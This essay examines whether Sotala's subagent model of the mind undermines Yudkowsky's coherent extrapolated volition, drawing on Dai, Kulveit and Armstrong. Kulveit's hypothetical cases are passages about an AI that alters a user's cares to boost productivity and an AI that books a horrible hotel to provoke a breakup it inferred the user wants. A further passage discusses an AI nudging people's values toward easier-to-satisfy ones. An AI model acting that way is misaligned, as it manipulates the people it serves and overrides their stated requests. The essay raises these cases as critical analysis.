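# Do Sotala's multiagent models of mind undermine coherent extrapolated volition?

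## What coherent extrapolated volition assumes about a single person

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, but only where those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published the idea in 2004. People still use it as a reference point when they discuss what a superintelligence ought to do.

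Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from each person's volition, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected more, rather than what they ask for now. Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that began in 2019, describes a mind as a collection of subagents. These are parts with their own beliefs or priorities that compete to steer thought and action, with no fixed hierarchy among them. If that is right, each person may not have a single volition to work out. How serious a problem this is for CEV depends on how unified it requires a person to be, and it requires less unity than its name suggests.

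### The 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted to give an AI a goal that would hold up even if its programmers had made serious moral mistakes. He thought a short list of good principles was hopeless. An AI that literally pursues a badly chosen target can do catastrophic harm. For example, one trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even a list that worked as intended would leave things out. Human motivation can be modeled as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …, with hundreds of terms, one for each drive. Ten commandments would give the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI would ignore the remaining couple of hundred, and might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. Programmers also have no more right than anyone else to decide the values of the future. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that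 the AI derive its goal from human minds by a stated procedure, which he called a dynamic.

Yudkowsky's basic case is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, and his volition is for box B. Extrapolation means working out what someone's wishes would become under stated improvements in knowledge and thinking. Here Fred only needs to learn where the diamond is. If he were a hunter-gatherer deciding what code a friendly AI should contain, he would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would write different code. Even so, today's Fred would not want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips.

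CEV applies several improvements to everyone. People would know more, as Fred would about the diamond. They would also think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

They would also be more like the people they wish they were, and this part of the proposal deals with conflicts within a person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the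 murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's wishes conflict, and Yudkowsky favours the one Fred would side with after changing in a way he already wants to change. The example is easy because Fred's moral belief, his hopes and his predicted regret all count against the murder.

The last improvement is that people would have "grown up farther together". The AI also extrapolates how they would interact, because nobody develops alone.

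The AI then looks for agreement. Its rule for doing so is a form of aggregation, meaning that it turns the preferences of several parties into one choice. Yudkowsky's rule considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. It keeps options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made.

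Before working out what Fred's volition favours, the AI checks whether Fred would want a given desire to count towards it. The procedure may also rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated wishes favour that. The extrapolation has to start with Fred as he is, or in Yudkowsky's phrase, "from the foothills of your current self", because it would be circular to define wisdom as whatever Fred would call wisdom if he were wiser.

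### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky did not expect extrapolated wishes to be tidy, and he offered three admittedly ad hoc measures of how messy they are. One of them, spread, is how unpredictable a wish is. You may predictably want a banana tomorrow, or the best possible prediction may be a 30 percent chance that you will, because the answer depends on quantum randomness, unknown facts or a computation too large to run.

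Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you are muddled if you would not want a banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly that you wanted it if you did not get it. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree with it once they heard it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

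All three weaken the AI's grounds for acting on "do this" much faster than on "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

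When spread and muddle together grow too large, the AI must not guess. It leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky would let it search a little first. It could vary how far it extrapolates and try two different orders for the steps, but if neither produced a coherent result, it should fail. Within two days of writing the essay, he moved the detailed rules for weighing agreement out of the core proposal because he feared they would make the procedure too hard to revise, but he kept the ban on forcing an answer.

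### Three assumptions about coherence

The complaint that CEV wrongly assumes coherence could be aimed at any of these claims:

1. People are coherent now.
2. Each person would become coherent under extrapolation.
3. Extrapolated people would agree on enough to act on.

Yudkowsky denies that people are coherent now. "Any given human is inconsistent under reflection," he writes, and people may want things that they do not want to want. That inconsistency is one of his reasons for extrapolating at all, so evidence that present-day people are divided does not by itself count against CEV. But CEV does require the present person to have some meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of their preferences should count or how those preferences should change. A wish to be a certain kind of person is one example. Meta-preferences need not be complete or even consistent, but without any usable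 ones the AI has no direction in which to extrapolate the person.

CEV also does not assume that each person would become fully coherent. Yudkowsky defines muddle as a property of the extrapolated volition, so he expects some contradictions to survive more knowledge and thought. In a 2008 comment quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explained that "coherent" means an AI running on an extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition will be coherent. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them.

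The proposal needs only a local form of individual coherence. Yudkowsky counts agreement only between volitions that are unmuddled and unspread "in the domain of agreement", so many people's extrapolated volitions must be clear on the same questions but can stay muddled on everything else. Someone permanently torn between two careers is no obstacle if they clearly do not want an AI to kill them.

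Yudkowsky later discussed a case of persistently incoherent preferences in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a site for explaining ideas about AI alignment. A diner prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those choices. A helper could still offer all three at once and see which the diner takes, serve the one the diner would enjoy most, or leave the toppings alone and make sure that the pizza is not poisoned. A sufficiently intelligent helper could also predict what the diner would ask for after learning that the preferences are circular. If that answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the circularity, Yudkowsky would fall back on one of the simpler kinds of help. He therefore allows that the result of reflection may depend on the route taken, which is known as path dependence,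 and treats this as a reason to do less. This works well for pizza, where every option is harmless and the diner can choose, but it gives less guidance where leaving a person alone would itself have large and lasting effects.

CEV depends on agreement between people more than on any other assumption. Nothing in the procedure makes their wishes agree, and Yudkowsky accepts that the AI might find nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense. The procedure would then be well defined but useless. He limits how much agreement is needed by suggesting that CEV might supply only "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to people themselves. A population may also be easier to predict than any of its members. For example, the AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would support a measure, while knowing little about whether a particular person would.

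Combining many people's volitions helps much more with spread than with muddle, because chance variation between individuals tends to average out. If nearly everyone is torn in the same way, say between safety and adventure, combining their volitions reproduces the conflict on a larger scale. A theory that inner division is normal in humans is therefore relevant to the agreement CEV requires, as well as to individual coherence.

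Yudkowsky argues that extrapolation should increase agreement because it would remove the factual errors and poor reasoning behind many disputes. He also argues that mutual hatreds would cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV*, expected further extrapolation to make coherence harder to reach, because people's ideas of who they would like to be come from abstract, distant thinking, where they diverge most. Both are armchair arguments, and both may be right, since learning facts, such as where the diamond is in Yudkowsky's example, should bring people together, while choosing an ideal self could well drive them apart.

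Yudkowsky is more confident on Arbital than he was in 2004 about how to handle failure. He says the AI should ignore matters on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings. If their wishes cohere on nothing, not even on avoiding being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, he thinks the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolated volition. That inference is fair about being eaten, but applied generally it would protect CEV from any discovery about human psychology, because every finding of incoherence would be blamed on the definition rather than on CEV itself. Yudkowsky partly guards against this by warning that a project needing a dozen tries at a definition has something badly wrong with its method. He also grants that every reasonable definition might fail, and that people would then need an entirely different notion of helping.

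### Related proposals, and Yudkowsky's later view

CEV belongs to a family of idealization proposals, which define what is good for people, or what an AI should aim at, by what people would want under improved conditions. In ethics, the family includes ideal advisor theories, on which a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions* groups CEV with the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think through its values before doing anything irreversible. None of these views requires people to be coherent now. Ideal advisor theories don't require agreement between people either, since they deal with one person at a time, but they depend more than CEV does on that person becoming coherent, a point their critics have pressed. If the advisor stays divided, the theory can't determine what is good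 for the person, whereas an AI following CEV can refrain from acting on the matter. The long reflection could work even if many individuals never made up their minds, provided that humanity as a whole agreed on enough to proceed.

Yudkowsky thinks much less of CEV as a practical target than he once did. He remarked in the 2004 essay that it was "already obsolete", but there he was criticizing himself for confusing a starting procedure with a pleasant permanent arrangement to live under. His view changed more substantially later. On Arbital he still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. He advises against it for a first AI, which should carry out some limited task, and suggests that a project's members might agree on CEV for their second. By 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, he was willing to accept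 a powerful AI that performed one pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's most recent statement on CEV itself is a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that one scheme for bargaining between extrapolated people would give enormous leverage to a small minority who sincerely wanted others to suffer. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even given a long time to deliberate. His stated reasons concern the engineering difficulty and the hazards of bargaining between people, and he does not suggest that a single person might lack a volition.

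### Many values and many subagents

Yudkowsky has always thought of human motivation as complex. His 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people do not set out to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Natural selection favours only this fitness, but early brains could not represent such an abstract goal. Evolution instead built in rewards for more immediate things that correlated with it, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, status and the welfare of one's children. Yudkowsky describes this as a single goal splintering into "a thousand shards of desire". People who could reason about consequences then pursued the rewards for their own sake, and invented contraception and chocolate.

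A person with a thousand desires can still be a single agent, though. Someone who wants both a quiet life and a famous one can weigh the two against each other using one set of beliefs about what each would involve. The sum U(x) has this form. Its many terms all evaluate the same x, the same picture of the situation, and the total settles the choice. Yudkowsky cautions that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the sum is only an illustration of how one agent could have many values. Subagents, however, can disagree about x. One part of a person may regard speaking up in a meeting as harmless while another regards it as dangerous, and control may pass between them from one hour to the next. Anyone computing a total would first need to know which part's picture of the meeting to use and how much weight to give each part, and adding more terms to the sum would not provide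 either.

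## How Sotala's subagents work, and what he concluded about values

Kaj Sotala began his sequence because he thought writers on LessWrong relied too much on a simplified picture of a person as an agent who has goals and beliefs and acts on them. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala (2019) calls this picture a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it leaves out start to affect the result. He blames it for what he sees as the biggest flaw in the original Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky and a few others that LessWrong grew out of. Those essays attributed many failures of rationality to cognitive biases, but Sotala thinks learning about biases has not made people much more effective. He wanted a more detailed account of what happens inside someone who fails to do what they think best.

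### One habit, step by step

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) gives the example of checking social media on his phone when he is bored. Before he had this habit, his mind wandered when he was bored and produced ideas and motivation. He thinks the old way was better, but he still picks up the phone. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's better judgement.

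The process starts when a feeling of boredom enters consciousness. Sotala draws on global workspace theory, in which the brain's many specialised systems exchange information through a shared workspace, and a person is conscious of whatever is in it. Subagents compete to put content there, and other subagents react to that content. Sotala treats the phone habit as a very simple subagent that responds to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone.

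That intention then competes for control of the body, which can carry out only one of several conflicting commands at a time. Sotala adopts a model from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others, in which brain systems send "bids" for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a region closely involved in selecting actions. A successful bid also inhibits rival systems. Sotala imagines someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. While all is quiet, the hunger system's bids win and suppress the threat system, so the diner does not leap up in a needless panic. When two velociraptors charge through the window, the threat system's bid becomes strong enough to reverse the inhibition, and the diner runs.

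When a bored person reaches for their phone, a slower, goal-directed system may bid for leaving it alone. But the habit has brought many small rewards, and every interesting post adds another. Often the person is already looking at the screen before they remember that they planned to do something else. Stress makes the habit even more likely to win, because habitual responses are fast and take little computation.

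To break the habit, Sotala suggests training a replacement, such as smiling and attending to pleasant sensations in the body before letting the mind wander. The person may first spend weeks just learning to notice the urge. Noticing it brings the intention into the workspace, where a goal-directed subagent can respond with a bid for the new routine. If the new routine feels better, reinforcement gives its bids more weight until it wins without help. Imagining the benefits vividly can bring in further bids, but only to the extent that the person believes the benefits will follow.

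Sotala defines akrasia as "subagent disagreement about what to do." Some subagents predict that putting down the phone would be better and others do not, so the person as a whole does not know that using it is a bad idea. The subagents that favor the phone often have good reasons. Its rewards are immediate and tested, while those of letting the mind wander are delayed and uncertain. The person also occasionally finds an article on the phone that prompts better ideas than daydreaming would have, and the phone is excellent for escaping uncomfortable thoughts.

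Sotala compares the whole contest to an implicit calculation of expected utility. He gives no formula, but if we leave out inhibition, his description amounts roughly to choosing the action a with the largest total

Σ wᵢ(s) · pᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability subagent i assigns to action a being the best, and wᵢ(s) is the weight of that subagent's bids in situation s. Each subagent contributes its own prediction and the weights change with the situation, which is not true of the terms in Yudkowsky's sum U(x). Sotala adds that evolution and culture set the weights in ways that favoured genetic fitness on average. The total therefore explains what a person does but is a poor guide to what they would endorse.

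### Protectors and the conditions for change

Some subagents have unusually strong influence. Sotala bases his account of them on Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a set of interacting parts. In his version, a default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do and does it, but protectors can override it. These are subagents that block thoughts or actions they predict will lead to harm, typically because something similar ended badly before.

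Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he takes on far too much, but refusing still feels dangerous, so he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. He still gets some requests, so a third protector brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. The planning subagent can see how this harms Eric, but it can't overrule the protectors and has no direct access to what they are guarding against.

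Sotala thinks such layers of fixes work tolerably well for most people and leave only a few minor neuroses. They work less well in very stressful surroundings, or when life changes and the old defences no longer fit. One protector may then trigger another until the person is almost unable to plan.

Sotala uses these cases to work out when people change their behaviour. The mind as a whole must assign a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better, and no heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, can be blocking it. The person also needs enough slack in their life to try the new behaviour and see how it goes. When these conditions hold, change can be easy. For example, if someone points out that you could save time by doing your chores in a different order, you will probably just switch.

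Sotala calls a person coherent if they switch to a better strategy for achieving their goals once they become aware of it. Yudkowsky uses the word for agreement among wishes, so a finding about one kind of coherence does not automatically apply to the other. Sotala also tries to explain why people are as coherent as they are. He starts by noting that many ways of aggregating several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ordering, and asks how a person made of subagents still manages to eat, stay alive and raise children. His answer allows a person to feel torn while the system as a whole behaves sensibly, because a protector may be right about the danger. Anyone who uses his model to argue against CEV also has to accept its account of why people are coherent.

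### Integration

Besides adding protectors, the mind can revisit the memories that produced them. IFS calls the subagents that hold painful memories exiles. When something in the present resembles the original hurt, an exile may push a memory or feeling into consciousness, and protectors try to keep it out. Therapists try to use this conflict to trace the reaction to its source. If Eric can recall being punished for refusing and also recognize that he no longer lives in that home, the prediction behind his first protector loses its support, and the protector can relax.

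This is integration, in which a conflict between subagents ends because their beliefs come together and one or both change. Sotala found a general account of it in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley, which explains effective therapy as belief updating. The book relies on memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change before the brain stores it again. If a person reactivates an old emotional belief and meets convincing evidence against it at the same time, the belief can change. Otherwise, they may only learn a second response that competes with the first. Sotala thinks meditation also helps, by making people more aware of what is going on in their minds, so they notice more of their internal conflicts and can resolve them.

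Sotala attributes subagents to memory networks that the brain has not integrated, and he treats this fragmentation as a matter of degree. Everyday procrastination is at the mild end, dysfunctional beliefs are further along, and post-traumatic stress disorder, borderline personality disorder and dissociative identity disorder are at the severe end. A theory of extrapolation would then have to account for people who differ greatly in how divided they are, and the same person might be less divided after therapy than before.

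Sotala thinks integration may not happen even when it is possible. A subagent that treats a belief as dangerous to hold or express will try to keep it out of awareness, and the danger can be real if friends or colleagues punish people for that belief. He thinks resolving such conflicts sometimes takes a safer community as well as work by the individual. He also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on why minds lack direct self-control. Minsky once stayed awake to work on a dull problem by making himself angry, imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He argued that a person who could simply switch off sleep or hunger would soon die. Some division between subagents may therefore be worth keeping.

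### How well supported the model is

The best-supported and least surprising part of the model is the distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. Experiments on animals and people support it, and show that long training and stress both favour habit. Chronically stressed rats, for example, keep responding the same way when the value of the outcome changes. Sotala acknowledges that neuroscientists only partly understand what happens when someone gives in to a compulsion, and that calling a habit a subagent simplifies drastically. Redgrave's account of bids explains how a brain selects one action from several, but it does not show that people contain lasting parts like Eric's protectors, each with its own beliefs about the past.

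Global workspace theory has had a mixed record since Sotala wrote. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test designed with supporters of the theory's neuronal version and of a rival, integrated information theory, who had committed to conflicting predictions in advance. The researchers showed images for varying lengths of time to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. The researchers mostly did not find the second burst, and the frontal regions carried less information about some features of the images than the theory predicted. They did find some of the predicted communication between frontal and visual areas. The rival theory also failed an important prediction. The results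 weaken the neuronal version of workspace theory, but Sotala mainly needs the looser idea that separate systems share information and compete for influence, which the experiment did not test.

Sotala has much weaker evidence for the therapeutic side. He recommends IFS because it worked well for him and several people he knew, though he admits it seemed fake to him at first. He then built a similar model out of mechanisms familiar from machine learning. This shows that a mind could work this way, but many other designs might produce the same behaviour. He also now has a professional interest in the subject, since he earns part of his living as an emotion coach.

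Readers of the akrasia post also questioned Sotala about memory. One accepted that people reprocess old memories but doubted that other animals do, and suggested that a rabbit frightened in an open field might lose its fear simply by visiting safely enough times. Another replied that researchers first discovered memory reconsolidation in rats, but warned that *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* is biased because its authors are arguing for their own therapy. When a third reader proposed testing the model against dissociative identity disorder, Sotala said he wanted to finish a rough sketch first so that he would know exactly what he was claiming, and he discussed the disorder in a later post.

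The most important doubt concerns what a subagent is. A reader suggested that the brain might run one background process that acts on many hidden beliefs and goals, so that a "protector" would be just the effect of one such belief. Sotala found this very plausible and replied that many subagents could come from the same kind of program acting on contradictory beliefs or goals. He said he did not know how to test which possibility was right and would leave this part of the model undefined. The answer matters for CEV because better information should remove many contradictory beliefs but may leave contradictory goals unchanged.

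### Sotala on values and CEV

Sotala was sympathetic to CEV long before he wrote the sequence. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala (2007) called it the proposal that "currently seems most promising" for defining what a friendly AI should do. He liked that it would draw values directly from people's minds, so programmers wouldn't have to specify them. In his summary, the AI would mainly take into account the parts of people's minds that they wanted it to. At the time, he took for granted that people could say which parts those were. In 2022 he added a notice calling the essay outdated, though his only example was that nobody uses the term "Friendly AI" any more.

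He later concluded that such proposals lacked an adequate account of what values are. *Desiderata for a model of human values* (Sotala, 2015) argued for understanding one person's values before trying to combine many people's. A utility function seemed inadequate for this, because a drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and people can sincerely endorse contradictory values when they consider different situations. Sotala wanted a model that would represent such conflicts and how people resolve them, and that could predict how their values would change.

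In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala cited CEV among the approaches that had not yet given a satisfactory definition of human values, and proposed a definition himself. He proposed that values are concepts that sum up situations where a person has previously received rewards, and that have therefore come to feel good or bad in themselves. An AI could map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to rank outcomes. Sotala recognized that the rankings might be inconsistent, and drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral reasoning to address this. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman, and they may go back and forth until one side feels right. The AI could predict how they would settle the question, and could consider many more intuitions at once than they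 could.

Sotala noticed that this process might not have a unique end point. Intuitions that lose out in one dilemma may weaken, and if they would also have influenced a second dilemma, a person's conclusions can depend on which dilemma they consider first. Yudkowsky treats this path dependence as a reason for an AI to do less, but Sotala saw an opportunity in it. If a person has no single correct set of final values, the AI might nudge them towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, provided their present values allow it. The same flexibility might help many people arrive at values they could share. That would make agreement easier, but the AI would then be helping to choose the values it was supposed to discover, limited only by the permission of a person whose values are in conflict. Sotala also conceded that his definition did not fully explain inner conflict and would need to draw on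 models with separate mental modules. The sequence he began three years later describes a mind with competing parts of that sort.

Sotala's fullest remarks on what subagents mean for values are in a comment under the akrasia post, replying to a reader who had asked about AI alignment and suggested that any real solution would have to respect people's internal incoherence. Sotala said he was still working out his view. He wrote that people's values mostly concern predicted experiences, such as feeling loved, rather than everyday physical objects or the particles that make up the universe, and that people use their knowledge of the world to work out how to have those experiences. The set of concepts in which people hold their values "shatters into a thousand shards", which are different models belonging to subagents with different priorities. Yudkowsky had used nearly the same image for human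 desires, but Sotala applies it at a deeper level, to the models of the world that people use to form their desires.

In the same comment, he describes ethics as a continuing negotiation. Within one person, its purpose is to find principles that all the subagents can broadly accept as serving their interests. These principles are needed because the balance of power among the subagents keeps changing. Fear or sexual arousal can temporarily give some subagents more influence, and without agreed limits they might do things that the others would reverse as soon as the mood passed. Ethics serves a similar purpose between people. On this account, murder is wrong because the overwhelming majority would prefer to live in a society where nobody gets murdered.

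Sotala therefore doubts that ranking whole worlds from better to worse is a useful goal. He compares it to asking whether a hammer or a saw is better in general, when the answer depends on the job. Different situations activate different subagents, so a person's implicit ranking of two worlds may change with the details they are considering. An AI that tried to extrapolate the ranking could get different answers by describing the same worlds differently. CEV can tolerate some of this inconsistency, since it needs people's wishes to be clear only on the questions where it acts. The principles that Sotala hopes subagents can agree on also resemble the limited common ground that Yudkowsky wanted to find between people. But Sotala describes subagents that keep negotiating as new problems come up, so an AI that extrapolates a person has to predict where the negotiation would go or decide when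 to stop it.

He offered these thoughts as fragments and said he had others that partly contradicted them. Neither the akrasia post nor the introduction to the sequence mentions CEV, so the objection that subagents undermine it is an inference from his model, not an argument he makes there. *Multiagent Models of Mind* grew to 22 posts, ending with a December 2023 post on what multi-agent views of the mind imply for AI takeover. His early enthusiasm for CEV doesn't show whether he would accept the objection now.

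## Whose wishes to extrapolate when a person is divided

Extrapolation has to start from something a person already wants. Before an AI can work out what Eric would want if he knew more, it must decide what counts as Eric's wishes now. His protectors and his planning subagent pull in different directions. Sotala's model suggests the following objection to CEV at this step:

1. A person's behaviour comes from subagents with different beliefs and priorities.
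2. The influence of each subagent changes with fear, arousal and context.
3. "What this person wants" can therefore mean several things, and acting on one of them may defeat another.
4. Nothing in the mind marks one of these as the person's real wishes.
5. So an AI cannot simply read a starting volition off a person, and its designers have to choose how to construct one.

People could still have volitions if this is right. But Yudkowsky did not want programmers to have a privileged say over the future, and here they would be deciding which parts of each person's mind count.

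The claim that nothing in the mind marks out the real wishes needs the most support, and Sotala offered some in a LessWrong comment. He was answering a reader who thought that nobody could weigh two ultimate values without a shared measure. Sotala imagined a mind that wants games in ordinary conditions, food when its blood sugar is low and escape when it is in danger. If it is hungry and in danger at once, it freezes. This mind settles every conflict without measuring games, food and safety on a common scale, and its responses may have evolved because they were useful on average. An AI could learn exactly what such a mind does in each state and still not know whether it wants games more than food.

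### Several meanings of "what this person wants"

LessWrong writers encountered this problem ten years before Sotala's sequence. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) described a very simple agent with two subagents, as a test for anyone who proposed to extract or extrapolate human preferences. The master, representing the unconscious, wants health, sex, status and power. The slave, representing the conscious mind, wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master has made it want. Only the slave can act, but the master steers it with pleasure and pain and by rewriting its values, normally without the slave noticing. A slave that loves number theory may suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, because the master has found a better route to status.

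Dai saw three ways to extract preferences from this agent. If an AI treats it as one individual, the master's goals look like its true values and the slave's look like means to them. The AI could instead count only the slave, which is conscious and in charge from day to day, but the answer would then depend on when the AI looked. Or it could seek a compromise between the two, an approach Dai associated with the economist Robin Hanson but did not really understand. One commenter explained that the master and slave are in conflict because the master adjusts the slave's values slowly and imprecisely, and the slave suffers because it doesn't foresee the changes.

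Other commenters were less troubled. One pointed out that conscious minds will be designing the AI, so whatever they choose already expresses their preferences. The same commenter saw nothing wrong with randomness, because people don't love their partners any less for having met them by chance. Another thought that no method was objectively right and that people could take whichever preferences they liked. These commenters accept that somebody has to choose but don't think this is a problem. That view is reasonable for a person building an AI for their own use, but much less so for a programmer choosing for everyone else.

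Sotala's model makes the choice even harder. In Dai's model, the master has stable goals and a superior position, so one can at least argue that its goals are the agent's own. Sotala's subagents have no fixed hierarchy, and none of them obviously represents the whole agent.

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, put the question more generally. His toy person has any number of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. He lists three things that the person's wants could be, and Eric can illustrate each:

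- The output of the existing mechanism. Eric says yes to a request and later collapses from exhaustion.
- The wishes of the individual parts. Eric wants to be safe from anger, and he also wants his evenings back.
- The output of an improved bargain, in which no part could get more without another getting less. Eric might refuse the requests that he can refuse safely.

Kulveit sees problems with all of these options. The existing mechanism for combining a person's parts neglects some of them, and an AI that serves only that mechanism's output may learn to change the person. If you ask such an AI to make you more productive, it might make you stop caring about friends, family, sport and art, which compete with work for your attention.

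An AI that acts on the wishes it infers behind a request can do just as badly. In his other example, you ask for a nice holiday destination for you and your partner. The AI simulates years of your internal dialogue and concludes that you really want to break up, and are staying together only because you fear living alone. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

CEV would probably not book that hotel, because Yudkowsky is cautious about having the AI bring things about. That caution limits how the AI acts on an answer, but it doesn't establish whether the request, the fear of being alone or the simulated conclusion best represents what you want.

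The improved bargain also becomes harder to define once the parts disagree about facts, as Sotala's do. Kulveit cites a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would, by the players' own estimates, be better for one and no worse for the rest, then over time it must favour the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If Eric's protectors keep predicting punishments that never come, such a policy would give less and less weight to their wishes as well as their predictions. Kulveit calls this "somewhat cruel", and notes that parts with simple values would gain an advantage because they could spend more effort on modelling the world.

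He thinks CEV aims at the right problem but is far from a solution an engineer could use. He asks how its attractive list of requirements would translate into training objectives and code. He also objects to leaving the matter for a future superintelligence, because AI systems already have to deal with divided users.

### A robot that turns on the radio

In January 2019, Stuart Armstrong used the example of a robot to show why looking inside a mind may not settle what it wants. The robot has to move object A into storage, but object B is in the way. The top level of its planning system commands it to grip A, and a lower level works out that it must first grip B and move it. The robot turns on the radio before gripping B, then finishes the job normally.

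Two different programs could produce this behaviour. In one, the part responsible for B has a single goal, to grip B. It has two plans for doing so, turning on the radio and reaching for B, and it tries the radio first, perhaps because the radio's vibrations once shook B loose. In the other, the same part has two goals, to grip B and to reach a state labelled "enjoyment", and it turns on the radio to achieve the second.

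With the first program, the robot wants to move A and makes one mistake. More knowledge would correct that mistake, just as it corrects Fred's guess about the diamond. With the second program, there is no mistake to correct. The robot's goal could be to move A, to play music, or some mixture of the two, and Armstrong considers its true goal underspecified. The part that likes music might be like an employee who carries out a manager's instructions but has interests of their own, or it might equally be like a module in a brain that the rest of the brain does not endorse.

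Sotala left open whether his subagents come from contradictory beliefs or contradictory goals. The difference matters for Eric's protector, as it did for the robot. If the protector is like the robot's first program, learning that refusal is now safe should quiet it. If it is like the second, it wants approval for its own sake, and learning that refusal is safe will not change that. Real minds may not separate beliefs from goals so clearly. In a 2007 discussion of CEV, one critic argued that most human goals contain layers of belief, so an AI that replaced every human belief with its own would be left with only biological drives. A defender replied that everyone has some separation between beliefs and desires, and that in some people it is clear enough for an AI to help them.

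Armstrong proposes looking for meta-preferences. If the robot also had a module that reviewed its performance and kept recommending that it delete the enjoyment goal, that would be strong evidence that the system as a whole favours storage and that the music is noise. Other modules might protect the music, as a company's legal and personnel departments protect decent working conditions even at some cost to shareholders. Without any such modules, Armstrong thinks there are many equally valid ways to assign the robot a goal.

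CEV relies on the same idea. Yudkowsky discounts Fred's hatred because Fred hopes to lose it. A LessWrong commenter gave a gentler example, in which someone values heat in their mouth without realising that it can come from temperature or from spice. When they learn this, they might decide that they value one, both or neither. The commenter argued that the AI should ask how the person wants to be extrapolated, and that nobody else should choose for them.

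But subagents can disagree at this level too. Kulveit expects people to have many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, possibly infinitely many. One part of a woman may want her to become more disciplined, while another may want her to become more relaxed about discipline, and she would be satisfied after either change. On Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly concedes that giving people more self-control, one of the improvements CEV grants them, leaves open which of their parts ought to be in charge of the others.

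The answer to the commenter's question may also depend on who is in charge when the AI asks it. As a partial remedy, moridinamael (2021) suggests in *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* that something counts as a genuine want if the person says they want it beforehand and would predictably still say so after getting it. This test filters out wishes that last only as long as a mood. It works poorly when getting the thing changes the person, because the disciplined woman and the relaxed one might both pass.

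Meta-preferences can therefore determine which volition to start from when they mostly agree, as Fred's do, but the objection still applies to people whose meta-preferences don't mostly agree.

### Whether there are values to read at all

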